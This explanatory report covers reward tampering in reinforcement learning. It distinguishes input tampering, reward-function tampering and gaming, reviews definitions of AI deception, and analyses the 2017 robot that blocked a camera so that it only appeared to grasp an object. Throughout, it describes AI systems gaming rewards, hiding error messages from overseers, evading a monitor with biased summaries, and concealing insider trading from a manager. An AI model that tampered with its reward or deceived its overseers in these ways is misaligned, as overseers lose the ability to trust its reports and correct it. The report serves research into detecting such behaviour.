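# Fooling an evaluator's observations versus altering one's own reward signal

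## What are the two ways to gain reward without doing the task?

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores for its behaviour instead of from examples of correct answers. An agent can tamper in two ways. In input tampering, it changes how the world appears to whatever judges its work, so that a sound judgement is based on false information. In reward-function tampering, it changes the rule, code or training feedback that turns information into a score. Either can raise the score without the task being done. Researchers have reported examples in robots, small simulated worlds and language models, and they disagree about what to call them.

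### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the agent is a program that chooses actions, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, for which the state might consist of the positions of the dirt and obstacles in a house. Each state has a reward, which is a number. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to every available action in a given state. Training aims to find a policy that has the largest expected total reward.

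Training methods vary, but they generally strengthen whatever preceded a high reward. One of the simpler methods is REINFORCE, which Africa and Ting (2026) used to train language models in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*. The model writes a response and receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, which is a running average of recent rewards, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the response more probable if the difference is positive and less probable if it is negative. The update depends on the response and the size of the reward, not on how the reward came about, so a response that earned its reward by good work is reinforced just as much as one that earned the same reward by corrupting the score.

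The introductory text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy optimises the reward its designers implemented, even if they had a different one in mind. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage completion of the task, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives.

### From the block to the number

Suppose an engineer wants a robot arm to put a red block in a box. A camera photographs the table, and a scoring program returns 1 if it finds the block in the box in a photograph and 0 if it doesn't. The learning algorithm trains on that number. The reward process is the whole chain from the block's actual position through the photograph and the program's result to the number. The camera and program together form the evaluator, which judges the work. In other set-ups, the evaluator is a person watching a video, a suite of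 software tests, or a reward model (a neural network trained on human judgements to supply the reward in place of humans). The overseer is the person on whose behalf the evaluator judges, in this case the engineer.

The engineer intended the arm to move the block into the box, so that the photograph would show it there and the program would return 1. But the arm may also be able to interfere with a later step. An example of input tampering is hanging a photograph of a filled box in front of the lens. The camera then photographs that picture, and the program applies its rule correctly and returns 1, even though the block is still on the table.

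If the arm's controller runs on the same computer as the scoring program, it can get the same score by rewriting the program to return 1 for every photograph, even though the camera still shows an empty box. This is reward-function tampering. Everitt and colleagues include interference with the program's output in this category, so overwriting its answer in memory without changing the program would also count.

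An agent can also alter its reward function more slowly, by corrupting the data used to train it. Engineers often can't write down a good scoring rule, so they label some photographs by hand and train a reward model on the labels. An arm that slipped mislabelled photographs into the training set would change the rule later used to score it. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering and treat it as a form of reward-function tampering because it ultimately changes the function.

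Some cases of feedback tampering are hard to classify. Suppose the arm stages a scene that misleads the person who labels it. The label is wrong, and so is the reward model that learns from it, which looks like both kinds of tampering at once. This report treats such cases as input tampering because the arm interferes with the person's view of the table, and the person judges soundly based on what is visible. The damage to the reward model is a consequence. It would be reward-function tampering if the arm changed the label after the person gave it, or changed the standard the person used to give it.

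### The definitions

Everitt and colleagues write the observed reward at time t as

R_t = R(S_t; Θ^R_t)

where S_t is the state and Θ^R_t (a capital theta) is a parameter that stands for the reward function in force at that moment. In the example it is the text of the scoring program. The intended reward has the same form with a different parameter, R(S_t; Θ^R_*), where Θ^R_* stands for the function the designer wanted.

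Reward-function tampering works through Θ^R_t, but not every change to Θ^R_t is tampering. The engineer may find a bug and fix it. In the formal model the next value of the parameter can depend on its present value, on the intended function, on the state and on the agent's action, so the same equation covers repairs by the user and interference by the agent. To tell the two apart, Everitt and colleagues start from the conditions under which the user expects the implemented function to match the intended one, now or eventually. Typically these are that the agent leaves the source code alone and doesn't meddle with the feedback. An agent tampers when it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail. This has a consequence that is easy to miss: an agent that dodges a correction tampers as well, even though the code stays exactly as it was. (Their own illustration is a small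 grid of squares on which the reward for pushing rocks and diamonds can change.)

For the other kind they need a second equation, because a reward function rarely has access to the state itself. It gets an observation,

O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t)

where Θ^O_t describes how the relevant facts about the world show up in the observation. In general the reward may depend on the whole history of observations and actions. The scoring program in the example uses only the latest photograph, and for it the chain collapses into one line:

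R_t = R(O(S_t; Θ^O_t); Θ^R_t)

An agent can raise this number by changing S_t, Θ^O_t or Θ^R_t. Moving the block changes S_t. Input tampering changes Θ^O_t, though some variation in the relation between world and observation is harmless. For example, a camera mounted on the arm would show the table from a new angle whenever the arm turned. Variation becomes tampering when the agent pushes the relation outside the range the designer intended.

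The hung photograph fits this definition even though the camera works as built and records what is in front of the lens, which is itself part of the state of the world. Everitt and colleagues raise this case and answer that the relation that matters is between the observation and the task-relevant features of the state, here the position of the block. In a footnote they offer a test, which they admit is somewhat loose, of how the reward function's input would have changed if someone had intervened on the feature a moment earlier. Taking the block out of the box changes the camera's image when the lens is clear but not when the picture is in the way, so the image no longer carries information about the block. The same reasoning applies to a human judge with good eyesight who is looking at a staged scene.

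The drawback of this answer is that "task-relevant" and "intended range" depend on what the designer wanted. Everitt and colleagues accept the same dependence for the other kind of tampering. In their account, nobody can tell from a list of states, actions and rewards alone whether an agent has tampered with its reward function, because somebody must first say which part of the environment counts as the reward function. Until then, changing a file on a disk is no different from changing anything else in the environment.

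Neither definition refers to what the agent knows. Everitt and colleagues analyse incentives, and say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the observed reward. They leave open what sort of agent could exploit such an opportunity, writing that it might or might not take advanced causal reasoning. Calling a behaviour input tampering or reward-function tampering therefore describes which link it altered, but not what went on inside the agent.

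Input tampering is possible when the evaluator has an incomplete view, so that two different states of the world can produce the same observation, as the forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* points out. Reward-function tampering requires the function or its output to be a part of the world that the agent can reach. Input tampering also increases reward only if the reward depends on the observation rather than directly on the state, a point that Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) make with a causal graph in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*.

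The difference matters to an engineer in practice. A scoring program takes a definite string of bits as input, so the engineer can feed it any photograph and check the answer. The function from the world to the photograph takes the world itself as input, so nobody can test its cases in the same way. The remedies also differ. A reward function with access to the full record of actions could, in principle, withhold reward from an arm that had hung up a picture, but not from an arm that had already replaced the function, because the replacement now computes the score.

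### Gaming

An agent can also score well without interfering with the reward process. Suppose the engineer rewrites the program to award one point each time the block enters the box. The arm then repeatedly drops the block in and lifts it out. The photographs are accurate and the program runs as written, but the rule is faulty. This is gaming, and in the equation the agent gains the reward through S_t, as it does when it performs the task. Majha and colleagues cite the best-known real case, a boat-racing game in which the trained agent circled one spot to collect a stray reward repeatedly and never headed for the finish line.

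Much of the literature does not distinguish between these two ways of gaining reward. "Reward hacking" and "specification gaming" usually cover any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward, which is how *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines them. That paper separates flawed scoring rules from environments with exploitable bugs, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort cases by where the exploit happens, and their last class includes test rewriting, reward tampering and "camera-angle hacks". That grouping suits a survey of everything that can go wrong with a score, but it hides the difference between changing the scoring rule and changing what the evaluator sees.

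Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering in their introduction, but later describe input tampering as a specific variety of gaming in which a tampered input fools the reward function. This is understandable, because a better scoring program might have recognised that it was seeing a hung photograph, so in a sense the rule was at fault there too. But the photograph still tracks the block in the repeated-drop case, whereas it doesn't in the hung-photograph case. Because of this difference, "gaming" below refers only to cases like the repeated drop.

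### The quarrel over "wireheading"

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments in 1954 in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains, and the rats pressed a lever to stimulate themselves. Researchers use it in different ways for machines. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, uses it for an agent that takes control of its "reward signal and/or sensors", which covers both kinds of tampering. Majha and colleagues use it more broadly, for corruption of the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, the mapping that produces observations, or, in designs that compute reward from beliefs, the agent's beliefs. They built gridworlds in which a special tile corrupted one of the first four, and agents that planned far enough ahead went to the tile whichever one it corrupted.

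Other authors define "wireheading" more narrowly. Everitt and colleagues use it for tampering with the reward program or its output. The blog post *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, limits it to rewriting the reward function's source code and lists feedback tampering and input tampering separately. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) repeat that list in *Causal Machine Learning*. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses a still narrower definition, which covers only direct interference with the signal that enters the learning algorithm and treats editing the reward function as a separate item.

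Africa and Ting take nearly the opposite view. They define wireheading as manipulation of the measurement process, a subset of reward hacking "specific to tampering with the observation channel". Formally, an action is task-focused if it affects observations only through the state it brings about, and wireheading if it affects the observation directly. Their test case is a language model whose own grade for its answer becomes its reward. The definition fits that case well, but it doesn't fit the hung photograph. If the state of the world includes the photograph, then hanging it up affects the observation only through the state, so the action counts as task-focused. Everitt avoids this problem by appealing to task-relevant features. Africa and Ting also classify the case of a robot gripper that came between a camera and an object as ordinary reward hacking, although blocking a camera looks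 like a clear case of interfering with an observation channel.

The word "wireheading" is not always used in line with the formal categories. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents three internal "needs" that grow over time, and rewarded them both for reducing those needs and for a task, which was to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Some agents also had an action that reset all the needs to zero. Agents with this action learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. Metoyer uses "farming" for repeatedly picking up and dropping the key to relieve one need, which is gaming in the sense above. He calls pressing the reset "wireheading", but notes that in Everitt's terms it is input tampering, because the action changes the inputs to the reward function and not the function itself. The needs are variables inside the agent, so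 the two kinds of tampering can't be told apart by whether the change happens inside or outside the agent.

One author's definition of "wireheading" excludes what another author calls wireheading, and *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists "reward tampering" and "wireheading" as separate categories. The word therefore doesn't reliably identify which link an agent altered. The rest of this report uses the terms input tampering, reward-function tampering and gaming, and uses "wireheading" only where an author's choice of the word matters.

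## What would it mean to need a model of the overseer or of oneself?

The definitions of tampering don't specify what happens inside the agent, including whether it uses a model. A model here is an internal state that represents something in the world and lets the agent work out what would happen if it acted differently. An overseer model represents what the evaluator can see, believes or will approve. A self-model represents the agent as part of the world, including the reward process that trains it. Whether tampering needs either model depends on what "need" means.

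### Four senses of "need"

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software by running text commands. The assistant can add a suffix to a command that discards any error message. A person reads the log, which may be clean because the assistant left the system alone or because it hid the message from a failed installation. If the person assumes a clean log means nothing failed, training rewards the hiding. This is input tampering because the person judges sensibly from the log, but the log no longer shows whether the installation failed.

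The assistant needs no model of the overseer or of itself for the suffix to earn reward. The suffix earns reward as long as it removes the message and the person rates clean logs more highly. Lang and colleagues prove a more general form of this result for judges with a partial view. A program that added suffixes at random would earn the same high ratings whenever it happened to add this one.

The assistant can also learn the trick by trial and error, without a model. Suppose that half of all installations fail, that a clean log earns a reward of 1 and a log with an error earns 0, and that the assistant at first uses the suffix in about one in a hundred commands. Its average reward is then about 0.5. REINFORCE, the training method described earlier, compares each reward with that average. A plain command earns 0.5 more than the average when the installation succeeds and 0.5 less when it fails,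 so the adjustments roughly cancel out. A command with the suffix earns 0.5 more whether or not the installation succeeds, so the suffix becomes more common. The calculation uses only the reward, the average and the probability of a command, without representing the person, the log or the assistant.

An assistant still has to produce the behaviour by chance first. It can easily find one suffix this way, but it might never take twenty correct steps in a row if the early steps bring no reward.

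By contrast, an assistant that plans the trick uses the suffix before it has ever been rewarded for doing so, because it predicts the effect. It must at least represent that the suffix keeps the message out of the log and that the rating depends on the log.

Adapting to a change in how ratings are produced also takes a model if training didn't cover the change and the agent gets no new rewards to learn from. Suppose the company gives the person a second log that the suffix doesn't affect. An assistant with only the habit keeps adding the suffix until further training removes it. An assistant that represents where ratings come from can drop the suffix immediately or look for a way to alter the second log. The same applies if the company changes the process itself, for example by replacing the person with a program that tries to launch the software. In either case, an assistant without a model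 could still learn a new habit from further training, and one that had trained under many different judges might already have a habit for each.

### Models of the overseer

An agent can model its overseer in more or less detail. An agent with only a habit learned from reward has no such model. It adds the suffix in situations like those where the suffix was rewarded before. A more capable agent models what the evaluator's sensor registers, so it can predict what the log would contain, or what a camera would show, after an action it has never tried. It doesn't have to represent anyone drawing a conclusion from the log or the image, and no one does so if the evaluator is a camera with a fixed rule.

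A human judge also has beliefs that don't come from the log. An agent that models what the judge will believe can predict that an error-free log from an installation known for problems will look suspicious, or that a judge who has already heard about the failure won't be fooled.

Researchers who study animals have long argued about similar distinctions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a scale that Mitchell and Thompson proposed in 1986. Passive deception is like a stick insect's camouflage, which the insect can't turn off. Conditioned deception is a reflex or learned response to circumstances. An opossum, for example, plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door. In tactical deception, the deceiver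 acts in order to affect another's mental state, as a poker player does when bluffing.

Smith and colleagues suggest watching the dog when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that is some evidence of conditioning. They add that researchers remain unsure how much dogs understand about minds. The animal scale has no obvious place for an agent that plans around a camera, because a camera has no mental state to affect, and this is a good reason to treat a model of the sensor as a separate grade.

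### Models of oneself

An agent can alter its reward function out of habit too, if editing some file happened to come before a high reward. An agent that knows more represents that a particular file scores its work, and can plan to edit that file without representing that the score has any effect on itself. For example, a language model asked to make some tests pass may rewrite the tests, even if nobody will train it on the result. An agent with the fullest self-model also represents that the scoring process trains it, so that an edit would change which of its behaviours training strengthens. Such an agent may also have a reason to protect its reward function instead of changing it.

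To get from "this file scores the work" to "this file trains me", an assistant needs to work out which thing in the world it is, which is called self-location. Suppose a company trains two identical copies of the assistant on the same server, each with its own scoring file. A copy that had memorised a complete plan of the server would know about both copies and both files, but it still wouldn't know which copy it was, and so which file was its own.

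*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why standard theory offers little help with this. It describes Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and since he isn't in the game, he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and it may contain copies of her. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, resembles Alexei because it is modeled as separate from its environment and receives observations and rewards through fixed channels. It never has to work out which reward is its own, because its reward is whatever arrives through the channel, whereas Emmy can't assume that such a channel exists.

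Demski and Garrabrant discuss a proposal in which the agent keeps three things separate: what it knows by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects them. On the server, the bridging hypothesis would be that the computation having these thoughts is the second copy. They doubt that this is the right structure, and remark that nobody imagines babies learning this way.

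Self-knowledge also causes trouble for planning. To judge an action, an agent might calculate the probability of a good outcome given that action:

P(high reward | edit) = P(high reward and edit) / P(edit)

If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it won't edit the file, both probabilities on the right are zero and the result is 0/0, so the agent can't use this calculation to find out what the edit would have achieved.

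These gaps in the theory don't show that trained systems can't locate themselves. Many agents could also tamper with their reward while knowing much less about themselves. An agent that receives its reward as an input can notice that the reward rises after it edits one file and not after it edits the other, so it can identify the right file without any theory of what it is. A language model trained with REINFORCE needn't receive its reward as an input, because the algorithm can adjust the model's parameters after the response is finished. To plan around its own training, such a model would have to learn in some other way, perhaps from its prompt or from documents, that it is in training and what is scoring it.

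### Deception defined by effect and by intention

People often describe input tampering as deception. Whether that implies the system has a model of the overseer depends on the definition. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals, only that the false beliefs form a pattern that promotes some outcome connected with the system's training or functioning. Its examples include language models that repeat common misconceptions from the text they learned to imitate. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also sets intentions aside and defines deception by whether a signal leads its receiver to a false belief and to an action that benefits the sender. The software assistant deceives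 under both definitions once the suffix has become a habit.

Ward and colleagues (2023) proposed a definition of deception based on intention, using structural causal games, which are diagrams of how the decisions and payoffs of several agents influence one another. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and it knows which. It either defends or retreats. An opponent sees this move but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

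If the signaller always defends, the opponent learns nothing from the move and does best to hold back, because nine signallers in ten are strong. The signaller then gets 3 points when strong and 2 when weak, an average of 2.9. If it honestly retreats when weak, the opponent attacks and the signaller gets only 1 point in those cases, so the average falls to 2.8 and bluffing is better. But if the opponent were guaranteed never to attack, honesty would earn 3 points every time and the signaller would prefer it. Under this definition, the signaller intends to prevent the attack because the bluff is worthwhile only for that effect.

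The definition treats belief as behaviour too. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true and would have acted differently on observing that it was false. Deception occurs when one agent intentionally causes another's decision, the other has a false belief, and the first agent doesn't share it. In the war game, the opponent of a weak signaller therefore believes, wrongly, that the signaller is strong. The signaller doesn't share this belief because it defends whether it is strong or weak, so by this definition it has no belief about its own strength.

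*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls this account of intent "behavioral rather than mentalistic" and asks whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. If the person gave every log the top rating, the suffix would bring no advantage and training wouldn't favour it. So if "choosing" includes selection by training, the software assistant intended the high rating, even though it never represented the person. If only the finished policy's choices count, a fixed habit involves no intention. Sahbane and colleagues seem closer to the wider reading, because they treat systems as agents if they would adapt their policy when their actions affected the world differently, and they train the signaller by a simple form of reinforcement learning. On that reading, even a definition based on intention doesn't require a model of the overseer.

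*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, instead requires a deceiver to privately keep an accurate representation of the facts. An assistant that adds the suffix to every command doesn't meet this requirement, because it doesn't need to register whether any installation has failed. One that adds it only after detecting a failure might meet the requirement, but it still wouldn't need a model of the person who reads the log.

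### Competence without comprehension

Everitt and colleagues leave open whether tampering takes causal reasoning because "competence often precedes comprehension", a remark they credit to the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

It can be hard to tell whether a model planned to conceal information or only learned a reflex, as a case discussed by Smith and colleagues shows. Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model to summarise loan applications for another copy of the model, which made the decisions. The training data rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. Smith and colleagues think the model is more likely to have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities than to have planned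 the concealment, because the training environment was so narrow, but they say confirming this would take further investigation.

Researchers have also disagreed about CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Park and colleagues accuse it of premeditated deception. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to defend England. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, by contrast, cites CICERO as an example of a system learning to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent. The order of the messages is good evidence that the betrayal came before the promise, but it doesn't show how much CICERO modeled what England would believe.

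Flexibility is the strongest reason to attribute a model to an agent. A habit works in circumstances like those that produced it, so if an agent fooled a series of unfamiliar judges, on the first attempt with each, habit alone would be a poor explanation. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a supporting result about agents that perform optimally under a large set of changes to their environment. For almost all tasks of the type they study, they show how to reconstruct the environment's causal structure and probabilities from the agent's policies alone. They do this by mixing the changes in different proportions and finding the points where the agent's best decision switches. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal performance, the reconstruction has a small error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

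The theorem doesn't apply directly to tampering, however, because tampering changes the environment or the payoff function. The theorem covers tasks such as classification, where the agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines its payoff, and it excludes changes to the payoff function. It also requires good performance across a very large set of changes, so an agent that performed well with two or three new judges wouldn't meet its conditions.

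A story about beliefs and goals may fit what the agent did, but that doesn't show the agent needs a model either. *General agents contain world models* (2025) points out that one can assign a world model and a utility function even to a policy that picks its actions at random and so doesn't need them. Dennett's remark is a good warning about behaviour that researchers have seen in only one setting, but it is much less persuasive about an agent that succeeds in settings its training never covered.

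### Testing for a model

Smith and colleagues recommend placing a system in closely related scenarios, changing what it has reason to believe, and measuring how its actions change. To test for tampering, the experimenter can change what the judge can see, change which scorer is real, or check whether the agent tampers before it has ever been rewarded for doing so. During the first two tests, the agent should get no further rewards, because it could learn a new habit from them.

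Changing the overseer's information can show which level of overseer model an assistant has. If the overseer gets a second log and the assistant knows about it, an assistant that models either the sensor or the overseer's beliefs should change its behaviour. If the log stays the same but the assistant learns that a colleague has told the overseer about the failure, only an assistant that models the overseer's beliefs has a reason to change.

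*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports an experiment of this second type on two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played a trading agent that had bought shares after a secret tip about a merger and then had to tell a manager, Amy, whether it had received non-public information. In one version, Amy knew nothing about the source of the trade. In the other, she already knew about the tip. Shkolnikov measured how strongly the model favoured the false answer before the software picked one, because random sampling can select an answer that the model ranks lower. When Amy didn't know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen than when she did. The effects varied greatly with the wording of the question, from 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive framing to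 only 8 and 1 with negative framing.

A fixed habit of denial wouldn't depend on what Amy knew. But Amy is a character in a prompt, and a model can track what a character believes without representing whoever scores its work. The models may have treated the scene as fiction. When Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from a well-known honesty benchmark and asked who had probably written them, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

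To test for a self-model, an experimenter can set up two scoring files, only one of which feeds the agent's training, and then switch which one does. An agent that represents only that a certain file scores the work will keep editing that file, while one that tracks its own training should follow the switch. But an agent could also follow the switch without a self-model, by relying on a notice that says which file is live. A better test would use two copies of the agent, each with a live scorer, and check whether each copy edits its own. An agent that doesn't follow the switch may still have a self-model that it doesn't use, or it may not believe the notice.

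One test of planning is whether the behaviour appears before it has ever been rewarded, which requires a record of training from the start. A long and effective sequence of steps on the first attempt is unlikely to be luck. But language models learn from human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so they may have learned a trick by imitation, such as discarding error messages. The prompt can also supply the trick. Shkolnikov gave the models a goal and circumstances that made concealment useful, and in another condition also told them to conceal the source. The explicit instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

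Asking an agent afterwards whether it had a plan is unreliable, because models can report choices they hadn't made. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run was identical up to that point, so any choice already made would have been the same in all of them, yet the models' later answers were spread across the ten options. Reasoning that a model writes down before it acts is better evidence of a plan, although Smith and colleagues caution that such reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the action.

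## Did the robot that blocked the camera need a model of its judge?

A frequently cited case of an agent fooling a human evaluator comes from a 2017 project in which OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a robot to grasp objects. People compared short clips of the robot's behaviour, and the robot trained on a reward derived from those comparisons. It learned to put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

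The only first-hand account is a few lines and an animation in OpenAI's announcement of the project, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The post presents the robot as an example of policies that "trick the evaluators". The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to judge. The post says this addressed the problem but doesn't say how many training runs produced the trick, how long the robot took to learn it, or how well it grasped things afterwards.

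The technical paper on the project, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), doesn't fill these gaps. It reports eight simulated robotics tasks, seven Atari games and three new behaviours, including a backflip. None of them involves grasping. The closest is Reacher, in which an arm has to bring a green dot close to a red one. Grasping is also missing from the appendix, which prints the human judges' instructions for each task, and from the version published at the NeurIPS conference. The paper does explain the training method in detail, and since OpenAI describes the robot as a product of the same system, the method shows how such a trick could develop.

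### How human choices become a reward

The method uses two neural networks. The policy controls the robot, and the reward model takes an observation and an action and returns a number. Neither starts with any information about the task. Three processes then run side by side.

In the first process, the policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts. In the second, the software takes pairs of one- to two-second clips from the recorded behaviour and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says the two can't be compared, in which case the software discards the pair. In the third process, the reward model trains on all the choices collected so far.

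The third process needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues use a logistic formula. If r(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and r(B) is the same sum for clip B, then the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. Equal sums give 0.5, and a lead of about 2.2 for clip A gives 0.9. The gap between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts how often one will beat the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over those choices. A choice given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one given 0.1 adds 2.3.

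In the paper's experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, while the reward model supplied the reward for every interaction. Teaching the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

### How a robot could learn to block the view

A single camera doesn't record depth directly. A point a distance x to the side of the camera's axis and a distance z in front of the camera appears in the image at a position proportional to x/z. A gripper 10 centimetres to the side and 1 metre away therefore appears in the same place as an object 20 centimetres to the same side and 2 metres away. A person who sees the gripper overlap the object in the image can't tell from its position alone whether the two are touching.

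Suppose that nine times out of ten, the judges choose a clip in which the gripper covers the object over one in which it misses, and that they can't distinguish covering from grasping, so they choose each equally often. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI published none.) The reward model fits these choices best if it scores covering 2.2 higher than missing and grasping no higher than covering.

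Covering the object is also much easier than grasping it. To grasp it, the robot has to reach the right depth and close its fingers in the right place, but to cover it, the gripper only has to be somewhere on the line between the camera and the object. A robot that starts with random movements will cross that line long before it picks anything up. When the gripper crosses the line, the reward model gives a higher score, and the learning algorithm makes that movement more likely. Later clips contain more covering, the judges prefer those in which the gripper hides more of the object, and the reward model learns more precisely which gripper positions to reward. Once the robot covers the object reliably, learning to grasp it would earn no additional reward.

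This process doesn't require the policy to represent a person or a camera. The policy only has to connect what it observes with movements that raised the predicted reward. If the camera stays in one place, the best gripper position depends only on the object's position, so the policy can learn a fixed rule for where to hold the gripper.

The robot doesn't need a human judge to learn the trick. In many of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a program that compared the clips by their true scores, without changing the training method. Such a program would have detected whether the robot had grasped the object. But a cruder program that only checked whether the gripper overlapped the object in the image would have made the same mistake as the people, and the robot could have learned the same trick from it. So the robot hardly needed a model of human belief, since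 the trick would also work on a program that has no beliefs.

Two parts of the method deal with errors, but neither would have caught this one. One is the formula used in the software, which allows for a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This helps with occasional slips, which favour neither clip on average. But a judge who can't see depth errs in the same direction every time, and the reward model learns the error as if it were a preference.

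The other safeguard is that people keep comparing new clips throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, the policy sometimes exploited gaps in the reward model. In Pong, for example, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys. New comparisons correct such behaviour because a person can see what is wrong with it, but when the person can't, each new comparison confirms the mistake.

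Christiano and colleagues knew that judges have a limited view. They removed the standard penalties for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, from the simulated tasks because a human supervisor can't see torques directly. They also told the judges in the robotics tasks to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This is sensible advice, but a judge who follows it on a grasping task will give the robot credit for a grasp that only appears to happen. This is an instance of what Lang and colleagues proved about judges with a partial view.

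### What would have been evidence of a model?

OpenAI writes that the robot positioned its manipulator "so that it only appeared to be grasping" the object. This could mean that the robot intended to create that appearance, or only that its positioning did so. The published evidence supports only the second reading.

The researchers could have learned more by moving the camera to the other side of the table, giving the robot some way to detect the change, and stopping all further training. A robot that had only learned where to hold its gripper would have held it in the old position, where the new camera would have shown a clear gap between gripper and object. If the robot had instead moved its gripper into the new line of sight on the first attempt, that would have been good evidence that it represented the camera's point of view.

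The result would also depend on what the robot steers by. If it steers by images from the judges' camera, it could learn to keep the gripper on top of the object in the image. This habit would still work if the camera moved, even if the robot had no representation of the camera as an object in the room. The test is more informative for a robot that steers by the positions of its joints and of the object.

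However, if the camera had never moved during training, the robot could fail the test even if it was capable of learning a model, because it would have had no chance to learn what a change in the camera's position meant. Success at a new position would also be hard to interpret if the camera had moved often, since the robot might only have combined behaviors it had learned at nearby positions. Success at a camera position very different from any in training would be the most convincing result.

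Even that would only show that the robot represented what a sensor can see. To test for a model of the judge's beliefs, the researchers would have had to change what the judge knew while keeping the clips the same. OpenAI reports neither test.

The robot's response to the white lines is consistent with either answer. The lines probably worked by changing the judges' choices, which changed the reward model and then the policy. But a robot with a detailed model of its judges would also have given up a trick that no longer worked. The post doesn't describe when the robot's behaviour changed. If it changed as soon as the lines appeared, before the reward model had trained on any new choices, that would suggest the robot had predicted the lines' effect on the judges.

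So the robot didn't need a model of its overseer to earn the reward or to learn the trick. Nobody can tell from a short description and an animation whether it had one anyway.

### Which kind of tampering was it?

The judges' mistaken choices trained the reward model, so the robot corrupted its training feedback when it blocked the camera. Everitt and colleagues count this as reward-function tampering, although blocking a camera looks like input tampering.

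The reward model's inputs also matter. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues gave it the same screen images that the policy received. For the simulated robots, they used a much smaller network, with two layers of 64 units. They mention images only for Atari, and a footnote about the robotics tasks refers to "input features", which suggests that the network received quantities such as positions and velocities. They don't say so outright, and their paper doesn't include the grasping task, whose reward model may have worked differently.

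If the reward model received positions, its information about the gripper was always accurate, but it had learned the wrong value for one position. On a literal reading of the definitions by Everitt and colleagues, this is reward-function tampering and not input tampering, because the input to the implemented reward function was correct. During the long stretches when nobody was watching, the robot's behaviour also resembled gaming, since the robot collected reward from a faulty rule applied to accurate information.

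If the reward model received images instead, the gripper hid the object from it as well as from the person. The person's labels and the model's input were then both misleading, so both kinds of tampering took place.

Under either arrangement, the robot interfered first with the person's view, so the case counts as input tampering, like the staged scene described earlier. The repair supports this classification, because the white lines improved what the judges could see. Locking the file of labels or protecting the reward model's parameters would not have helped, since the robot had altered neither.

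### The tomatoes and the bucket

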